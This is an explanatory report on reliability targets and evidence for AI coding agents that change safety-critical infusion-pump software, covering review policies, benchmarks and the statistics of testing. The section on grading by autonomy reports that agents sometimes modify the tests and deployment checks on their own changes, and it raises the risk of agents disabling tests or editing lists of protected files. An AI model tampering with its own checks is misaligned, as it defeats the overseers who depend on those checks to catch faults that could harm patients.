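Under the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a company keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. It therefore has to compare the cost of each extra check with the harm the check would prevent.

Suppose a second reviewer would spend an hour on each change and catch half of the faults that now escape. Reviewing all 1,000 changes would take 1,000 hours a month and catch 2.5 faults, or one per 400 hours. Reviewing only the dosing changes would take 20 hours a month and catch one fault every 20 months, which is also one per 400 hours. Four hundred hours is a reasonable amount of time to spend stopping a possibly lethal dosing fault, but far too much to spend correcting a misplaced label. ALARP would therefore require the second reviewer for dosing changes only.

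This comparison needs an estimate of how often the software fails. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows how a bad estimate can lead engineers to work on the wrong part of a system. In its example, a system fails if software and its mechanical backup both fail, or if another mechanical part fails alone. The backup's failure rate is 10⁻² and the other part's is 10⁻⁵. Analysts commonly give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the other part look like the main risk. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, it and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴. That is ten times the other part's rate, so engineers should work on the software and its backup first. Ashmore thinks an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for such decisions, but concedes that producing one will not be practical for every program.

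Whether a check is reasonably practicable also depends on its price. If an AI reviewer did the second review for a few pence per change and caught faults that the first review missed, the manufacturer would have to use it on every change. But ALARP doesn't limit the total number of faults released. Each of 10,000 changes could pass the cost test while together they released far more faults than patients should have to bear, so the manufacturer also needs an absolute limit.

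### No worse than human developers

Companies that run online services often require only that AI do as well as people. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, set out to test whether AI review could at least match human review. *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI alone now approves more than 19% of Intercom's pull requests. Engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to backend code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones.

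The tenfold gap probably overstates the difference, because Intercom did not assign the work at random. Agents drive more than 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, so the work left to people is likely unusual. The figures also cover AI-written code in general, not just the changes that AI approved.

Vercel, which hosts websites, made a fairer comparison by looking only at changes that its AI classifier had labelled low-risk. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that engineers reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 that had it. The comparison is still limited because the engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and two reverts are too few to show a difference either way.

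Phamous and colleagues calculate that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, which is below their safety threshold of 1%. The repository currently merges about 12,000 unreviewed changes a year, the same number as the pump's agent makes, so a 0.6% rate would mean about 72 reverts a year. Vercel can accept that for a website, but the pump's manufacturer wanted no more than one faulty release a year.

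Matching people's failure rate is also a poor standard when volume rises. If people release 1,000 changes a month and five are faulty, an agent with the same failure rate that submits ten times as many will release 50 faulty changes a month. To keep patients as safe as before, the agent's failure rate would have to be a tenth of people's. A company should therefore compare total harm before and after. Intercom reports that total downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. That is better evidence than the revert rates, although other changes at the company may have contributed.

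A company that aims for parity with its human process also adopts that process's weaknesses. At Vercel, people approved more than half of the pull requests without comment and 18% in under five minutes, which shows that "as good as human review" can be a low standard. Phamous and colleagues go too far when they conclude that mandatory review was "already theater", because most changes are correct and a reviewer has nothing to say about a correct change.

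Many reviewers already expect more of AI-written code than of human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept a change without requesting further explanation once it had passed automated checks. For low-risk clean-up work, 86.2% were willing when a person had written the change and 73.6% when an AI had. Since both kinds of change had passed the checks, the gap reflects how much reviewers trust the author.

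### Error budgets

Operators of online services often decide in advance how much failure they will accept. In *Tenets of SRE*, which describes how Google runs its services, Treynor Sloss (2017) defines this error budget as one minus the availability target. A service with a 99.9% target can be down for about 40 minutes in four weeks. Developers may release new features quickly as long as the resulting downtime stays within that limit. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, the team halts nearly all changes and releases once the service has exceeded its budget for the preceding four weeks.

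A budget of this kind can be converted into a required share of correct changes. Treynor Sloss attributes about 70% of outages to changes. If changes also cause 70% of the downtime, their share of the 40-minute budget is 28 minutes. Suppose one released fault in five takes the service down, and engineers need 20 minutes to reverse the change. Each faulty release then causes four minutes of downtime on average, so the 28 minutes allow seven faulty releases. With 1,000 changes in four weeks and the same checks as before, 93% of changes would have to be correct, and an agent that gets 95% right would be good enough. If an automatic rollback restored the service in five minutes, the budget would allow 28 faulty releases, and 72% would be enough.

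The method works for services whose users lose only a few minutes when something breaks. Treynor Sloss names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to his rule that 100% is the wrong reliability target. Infusion pumps are also an exception, at least for dosing, because nobody can set a yearly allowance of overdoses and plan to use it.

An error budget also restricts releases only after the damage is done. In one of Google Cloud's scenarios, half of a service fails for an hour with no obvious cause, which exhausts the weekly and monthly budgets. If engineers still haven't found the cause after a week, they pause feature releases until the outage is more than 30 days old. A comparable policy for a pump would pause releases only after a patient had received the wrong dose.

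Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep working during a release freeze, changes build up and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable afterwards. An agent makes this worse because it doesn't slow down. After a two-week freeze, 500 changes would be waiting, with two or three undetected faults among them. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes how Google has since supplemented these methods with STAMP, a safety engineering technique that looks for unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed.

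### Grading by autonomy and reversibility

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A person who reviews an assistant's work can catch mistakes before they take effect, but an autonomous agent's mistakes take effect directly. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

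The formula gives a higher required pass rate when safeguards are removed. Without a reviewer, the pump's manufacturer would release ten faulty changes a month instead of five, and the agent would have to be right 99.96% of the time, instead of 99.92%, to reduce that to one a year. If the agent could also switch off the tests, nothing would stop its faults, and it would have to be right 99.99% of the time.

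Agents sometimes change the checks on their own work. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents changed both a program and the infrastructure that tests and releases it. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of these were merged without human inspection. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that automation authorised only 0.07% of merges in its sample of agent pull requests. Both findings can be true because a person can authorise a merge without inspecting the change. A company that grades changes by autonomy should therefore check whether anyone inspected the change, because the name on the merge doesn't establish that.

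The case for requiring a higher pass rate when changes skip human review depends on how many faults that review would catch. If reviewers catch half of the faults, removing them doubles the number that escape, but if they catch a tenth, the number rises by only 11%. In the trial by Phamous and colleagues, the only rollback they link to an incident came from a change that the AI classifier had labelled high-risk and a person had then approved.

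Reversibility matters too, as the error-budget example showed, but reverting the code doesn't always undo its effects. Vercel can restore an old web page in minutes. If a change to the pump's software deletes infusion records, the manufacturer can restore the old code but may not be able to recover the records, and no rollback can undo an overdose. The manufacturer could let an agent merge changes to a training page without human approval, require a person to approve changes to record storage, and apply the strictest limit to changes to the dose formula.

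### Scores that decide which changes need a person

A company that handles thousands of changes needs a quick way to grade them. Meta uses a statistical model that predicts how likely each change is to cause a severe incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that would have stopped 18.7% of severe incidents by blocking the riskiest 5% of changes, 27.9% by blocking 10%, and 84.6% by blocking half. Meta blocked 5% at weekends, when few engineers were on call, and half during periods of heavy use such as Black Friday.

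Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. It applies different cut-offs depending on who or what wrote the change, as Adams and colleagues explain:

| Source of the change | Eligible by risk score | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script without AI | All | Engineers approve the script once |
| AI agent, approved type of task with a strong safety record | Safest 50% | AI review, clean 60-day record, daily cap |
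| AI agent, other types of task | Safest 20% | AI review, clean 60-day record, daily cap |
| Person | Safest 5% by default | AI review, rules on the author's role; a person reviews later unless the change meets stricter criteria |

Each organisation within Meta can replace these defaults with its own. A clean record means no production incidents from that type of task in 60 days, few reverts and few rejections by people. The AI reviewer must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code. Daily caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes per type of task. People face a stricter cut-off than agents, probably because the agents get narrow, repetitive tasks.

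The system has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

Much of this difference comes from how Meta selected the changes. In the 2024 data, the safer half of changes caused 15.4% of the severe incidents, so the riskier half caused more than five times as many before any AI had reviewed the changes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random. They don't publish the incident rates, so nobody outside Meta can convert "a fiftieth" into an escape rate.

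The cut-offs are relative, so if every change became twice as risky, the safest 50% could still qualify. Meta moved one cut-off from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety afterwards, but they give no incident rates from before the move. A manufacturer working from a risk target would need the score to be a probability of harm.

Risk is also harder to predict when an agent writes the code. One input to Meta's 2024 model was the author's experience with the files, which has no clear equivalent for an agent. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, avoids this problem by scoring only the content of the change.

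A score that adds up several factors can also hide the most important one. *CCCE* (2026) proposes a weighted sum of six factors, including the size of the change, the number of projects that depend on it, gaps in its tests and how critical the software is to the business. Under such a score, a one-line edit to the dose formula could score lower than a harmless rewrite of the pump's screen labels, because the edit is small, well tested and affects only one project.

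Vercel requires a person's approval for high-risk changes, meaning those to authentication, payments or security, and for any change to 100 files or more. The company planned to end the trial if reverts exceeded 5.1%, three times their usual rate. Its AI classifier fails to label 8% of security changes as high-risk. If a similar classifier missed the same share of the pump's dosing changes, 19 a year would go through as low-risk. Vercel also has a fixed list of files for which a person must approve changes, however the classifier labels them. The pump's manufacturer could protect its dosing code the same way, provided the agent can't edit the list.

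Changing the model behind a classifier can change which mistakes it makes. The software company Ona lets an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes, and Ona's Benjamin Stark writes that the company treats swapping the model as a material change to its approval policy.

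## How reliable are coding agents when the same task is repeated?

The infusion pump's manufacturer needs an agent that gets about 99.92% of its dosing changes right. Most benchmarks report only the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent solved in a single run. Because an agent's code varies from run to run, that share doesn't show whether an agent that solved a task once would solve it again.

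### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents both average 90% on a set of tasks. One solves the same 90% of the tasks every time and always fails the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both would score about 90% on a single run.

Repeated runs separate them, and there are two ways to score these. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

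pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Over eight runs, the two agents look very different:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | Above 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

These are the two extremes. With independent attempts, any agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%.

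Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer who can ask for eight versions and recognise a good one. Pass^k is more relevant for autonomous changes, because nobody is there to pick the best version.

The steady agent is easier to deploy safely if its failures follow a pattern that someone can recognise in advance. A trial would then show the manufacturer which kinds of task it fails, perhaps those that involve unit conversion, and people could do those tasks instead. The erratic agent has no such group of tasks to withhold, so every change it makes needs the same scrutiny, however well the last one went. The pattern matters because a manufacturer rarely orders the same change twice and so has to predict how the agent will do on new tasks. If the steady agent's failures are scattered, its result on a new task is as hard to predict as the erratic agent's.

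Coding agents often retry until their code passes the checks, which can reverse the ranking of steady and erratic agents. Suppose each agent gets 1,000 tasks with up to eight attempts at each, and the checks miss one faulty attempt in ten. The erratic agent releases about 11 faulty changes, because a correct version usually follows a rejected one. The steady agent has 100 tasks that it can never solve, and it releases faulty code for 57 of them, compared with ten if it had only one attempt per task. A manufacturer with a steady agent should therefore pass a task to a person after the first or second rejection.

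### An experiment with 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistent agents are across repeated runs, along with three other aspects of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 models such as GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. They ran each agent five times on every task. Where a model allowed it, they set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero.

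| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Five identical runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool failures, altered data formats and five rewordings of each request |
| Predictability | Does it know when it has failed? | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Another language model inspects the record of each run |

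The score for consistency of results on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because its results are the same every time. This is probably why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks than on its easier ones.

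No model did well on consistency. Agents often solved a task in some runs but not in others, so pass@k was much higher than pass^k. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. The varying order makes the process harder to audit, even when the code is correct.

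Most models coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, but rewording the request caused more trouble. When requests were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves an agent few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading has little effect, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to take a completely different approach. A request to let nurses enter doses by weight is similarly open-ended, and two engineers would probably word it differently.

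The agents' confidence ratings have become more accurate on average. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence, and recent models, Claude in particular, came closer to this than earlier ones. But a model that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and gives every task 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its ratings don't show which tasks it failed. On GAIA, newer models' ratings were no better than older models' at separating successes from failures, and some were worse. On τ-bench there was some progress, but most models' ratings were still no better than chance for choosing which results to trust. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A manufacturer that had people review only the changes its agent rated with low confidence would be relying on a weak signal.

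Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations were rare, but each model had only 130 runs, five on each of 26 tasks. An agent that did something disastrous once in 1,000 runs would have an 88% chance of not doing it in 130 runs.

Rabanser and colleagues averaged the first three dimensions into an overall score. Over 24 months of model releases, that score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

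It is unclear how well these results apply to coding agents, because neither benchmark tests software engineering. Coding agents can use compilers and test suites to find some of their mistakes, and customer service has no equivalent. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, and neither scaffold was a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the models look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, so the results could already be out of date for the best agents.

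### Would a more capable agent make repeatability irrelevant?

Making coding agents more capable does not necessarily make them more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that solves every task is automatically consistent, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in whether their failures fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. An agent can also score highly on a benchmark and do much worse when the input changes slightly.

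An agent's average success rate is a better guide to its repeatability when the average is very high. If an agent averages 90%, its pass^8 (the chance that it succeeds on all eight attempts at a task) can be anywhere between 43% and 90%. If it averages 99.92%, its pass^8 must be between 99.4% and 99.92%, so the distinction between steady and erratic agents hardly matters. An agent that met the pump's requirement would therefore be repeatable too, at least on the kinds of task in the trial. But it is hard to show that an agent has reached 99.92%, and that the trial covered the wordings and conditions the agent will meet in use.

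### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements on software tasks come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task:

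chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ˢ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, and an 80% chance at a shorter length called the 80% horizon. Both horizons measure task difficulty in human time, and the agent usually works several times faster.

In METR's data, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third in all six runs, another third in none, and the rest in some. Its pass@6 was therefore about two thirds and its pass^6 about one third. With an even chance on every task, it would have solved only one task in 64 all six times, so GPT-5 was closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. Six runs are still too few to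 prove that a task is safe to give the agent, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed six times in a row 53% of the time.

Horizons have since grown longer and more uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures for estimating an upper limit. In March, METR (2026) reported that the estimate falls by 40% without the publicly available tasks, which would bring it to about seven hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to the newsletter *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, but METR warns that its suite cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

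In METR's original measurements, published in March 2025, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is about 2.4 hours. This estimate is rough because the ratio can differ between models and because, as METR found, the choice of tasks affects the 80% figure more than the 50% one. Errors in the recorded human times also tend to lower the 80% figure.

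### Why there is no 99% horizon

Extending the curve to higher reliability gives estimates that depend almost entirely on its assumed shape and are not measurements. With the same five-to-one ratio, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes, and a horizon of 11 seconds at the 99.92% that the pump needs.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and s, which are fitted to easy and hard tasks together. The 80% horizon is therefore not fully independent of the 50% horizon, as METR (2026) notes in a January post on the method's limitations. A model that improves on very hard tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. A 99% horizon would depend still more on how well the formula fits.

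In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. This is evidence that the assumption fits short tasks badly. An agent's chance of success must then be nearly the same on a 2-minute task as on a 30-minute one, so a tiny change in the required success rate could move the time horizon from one end of that range to the other. The horizon calculated for Opus 4.6, three and a half minutes, falls within that range.

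Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take a much larger benchmark. METR estimates that the benchmark would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, whereas its original study had about 170 in total. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If mistakes in their tests made 2% of the tasks impossible to solve, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

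METR expects time horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at a similar rate to those at 50% and 80%. Even if that is right, a growth rate doesn't show how long a task an agent can complete 99 times in 100 today. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify.

### How METR's tasks differ from maintenance work

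METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. The people METR times on these tasks know as little about them beforehand as the agent does. An engineer who has worked on the pump for years would finish many changes faster than those people could, so a 12-hour horizon does not correspond to 12 hours of that engineer's work.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that these differences make the results nearly worthless as a guide to real work. He cites METR's own list of them, including that few of the tasks punish mistakes or require an agent to use a limited resource efficiently. Both matter for a pump, where one wrong factor in a formula can kill and the processor has little memory. His criticism is strongest when a company reads a horizon as the length of job it can hand to an agent. Comparing two models on the same tasks is easier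 to defend, since both face the same artificial conditions.

Companies' records of their own work could give a more realistic picture. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's data predicted. Research tasks are messier than most code maintenance, so the gap between forecast and result may be smaller for a well-specified change to a pump's software.

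METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, as described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. This suggests more caution about letting an agent decide what the pump's software should do than about letting it implement a precise specification.

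### Code written to the rules for critical systems

A few researchers have tested models on the kind of code that goes into cars and medical devices. Their experiments are small, and most of the models are old.

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for checksum code that complied fully with MISRA C++:2008, the C++ counterpart of the MISRA C rules. A checksum is a short number computed from a message so that the receiver can detect corrupted data. The chatbots included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each wrote one file of 52 to 69 lines. A tool that inspects code without running it found 13 to 67 violations per file. DeepSeek's file had the fewest but did not compile.

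These counts overstate how bad the code was. Twelve of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's file came from a single line of test data, and ChatGPT corrected the one violation in the checksum code itself when Umer pointed it out. A coding agent that can run the analysis tool would get such feedback automatically. The experiment also doesn't measure repeatability, because it included only one file per chatbot.

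For *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Öztop (2026) gave six AI assistants the same two programming tasks three times each in December 2025. He asked for full compliance with MISRA C:2012 and collected 36 files. One task was to write a checksum. The other was to write an encoder that removes all zero bytes from a message so that a zero can mark its end, which requires careful memory handling.

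| Assistant | Working checksums at first try | Working encoders at first try | Rule violations per encoder file |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 9.7 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 9.7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 15.4 |
| Claude | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1.0 |

Each of the six assistants produced a working encoder at least once, but only ChatGPT did so three times in a row. Of the 18 encoder files, 12 worked on the first try. DeepSeek's one failure was in the test it wrote for its encoder, so 13 of the encoders may have been correct.

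Öztop calls ChatGPT the most reliable and Claude the least, but three runs each are too few to rank them. If all six assistants had the same two-in-three chance of success on each run, we would expect one or two to succeed every time and one or two to succeed only once, which is about what happened. The report's model names are also unreliable, since it lists a "Claude 5.5 Sonnet", which matches no Claude model available in December 2025, and gives two different versions of Gemini.

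In the last two columns, Claude's encoders broke the fewest rules but failed most often, so compliance with MISRA C is a poor substitute for testing whether the code works. The number of violations is also a poor measure of danger. About half of the violations in the encoder files were of one advisory rule, that a function should have a single exit point. Only three involved calculating an invalid memory address, which is far more serious.

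Neither experiment tested security. An encoder that writes past the end of its memory buffer can pass a test with a short message and still let an attacker take control of the device by sending a long one. Software for a pump connected to a hospital network would therefore need a separate security pass rate, the share of changes that introduce no weakness an attacker could exploit.

Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, came closer to how an agent works by letting a model revise its code until it passed a series of checks. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is small enough to run on a desktop computer, to write an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Their system checked the structure of each version, compiled it, analysed it against rules including MISRA's, and ran unit tests, which check individual functions. It withheld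 the details of unit test failures so that the model could not tailor its code to the tests.

In three separate runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 iterations to pass all the checks. It used eight of these on the unit tests and about four on the rule analysis. Kirchner and Knoll then tested the three finished programs in a driving simulator with a lead car that behaved randomly. All three kept a distance of about 10 metres, mostly between 8 and 12, and never braked harder than the limit of 5 m/s².

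A weak model with good checks produced three working programs out of three. This is weak evidence of a high success rate, because a process that works only 60% of the time would get three out of three about one time in five. The result also depended heavily on the checks, which had to reject about 15 versions for each one they accepted. If the checks had missed one faulty version in ten, they would have had only a 21% chance of catching 15 in a row.

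## How much failure-free testing supports a reliability claim?

Three successes in a row, as in Kirchner and Knoll's experiment, are weak evidence of reliability. A short formula gives the number needed for strong evidence.

### The number of trials

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. A trial could be one change by an agent, one demand on an alarm or one hour of pumping. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is 5% or less, a system that bad would rarely produce such a run. Engineers who observe one can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true failure probability is below p. The number of trials they need is

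n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

rounded up. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, n is close to 3 ÷ p. For 99% confidence, ln(0.01) takes the place of ln(0.05), and n is about 4.6 ÷ p.

| Claimed limit on failures | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,200 (the pump's agent) | 3,594 | 5,524 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
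| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

The infusion pump's agent has to get 99.92% of its dosing changes right, which allows one error in 1,200. To show this, the pump's manufacturer would have to see about 3,600 dosing changes in a row, each correctly judged to be right. The agent makes 240 dosing changes a year, so reaching that number through normal work would take 15 years.

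A system that only just meets its requirement will almost certainly fail a trial of this kind. An agent that gets one change in 1,200 wrong on average has a 5% chance of completing 3,594 without a mistake, and an agent with a tenth of that error rate has a 74% chance. The manufacturer could allow for one mistake by planning a longer trial, since about 5,700 changes with at most one wrong support the same claim. It would have to choose that length in advance, because extending a trial after a mistake lowers the confidence.

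For functions that respond to rare demands, the number of tests needed can be manageable. The chemical plant's protection system is allowed to fail on 2 demands in 10,000, so it needs about 15,000 failure-free demands. The plant produces one demand a year, but a test rig can simulate a pressure rise every few seconds. The software at Sizewell B went through extensive testing of this kind after the reactor was licensed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the tests supported a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand with high confidence.

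### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA calculated the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

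Butler and Finelli found that faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If a system gets one input a day and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

Reliability growth models seemed to avoid this problem by also counting tests from before the latest repair as evidence. Engineers test a program, repair each fault that causes a failure, and record how long the program runs between failures. The model extends the trend in these times to predict the program's reliability after the latest repair.

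Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. On the trend line they fitted, each repair divided the probability by about four. The flight requirement corresponds to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault can be repaired only after it causes a failure, which would happen about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, that takes 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

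The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show this with data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, its estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimated mean was 1,054 seconds, and testing had taken 70 times that long. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

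Growth models are also weak for safety-relevant software because most of them assume that repairs succeed, or at least that bad ones average out, but a single bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the last repair. If an agent repaired twenty faults a week and released each repair at once, each version would be in use for an average of about eight hours before the count restarted.

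### Even odds of another year

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a failure-free period implies about the next one. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t is

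t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure for a given time has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After a year without failure, for example, a pump has even odds of completing a second year and a 1-in-11 chance of completing the next ten years. A system would need a billion hours of failure-free operation to have even odds of surviving another billion.

An assessor with stronger initial beliefs can claim more, but then most of the claim comes from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants to claim even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor must already hold nearly that belief before the test starts.

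Such a belief might come from the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this chance is 11 in 12, which leaves much doubt for a flight-control system. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two software projects are.

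Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still held. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests, so the number of trials was less often the main obstacle. The remaining doubt was whether the test equipment worked properly and whether the "oracle", which judges each output, could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

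This is compatible with Ashmore's view that useful rough estimates of software reliability are sometimes practical. A simple shutdown function that a rig can test 46,000 times is a good candidate for such an estimate, unlike a flight-control program with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

### How a little doubt outweighs a strong claim

Confidence of 99% sounds high, but the remaining 1% can matter more than the claim itself. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a protection system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.001. Someone else needs a single figure for the risk calculation of the whole plant. Using 0.001 would ignore the 1% chance that the expert is wrong, and the expert has said nothing about how bad the system would be in that case. In the worst case it would fail on every demand:

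0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

The safe figure is therefore about 0.011, which is 11 times the claimed limit, and nine tenths of it comes from doubt about the claim. Claiming a lower limit would hardly help, because an expert who was 99% confident in a limit of one failure in a billion demands still couldn't support a figure below 0.01.

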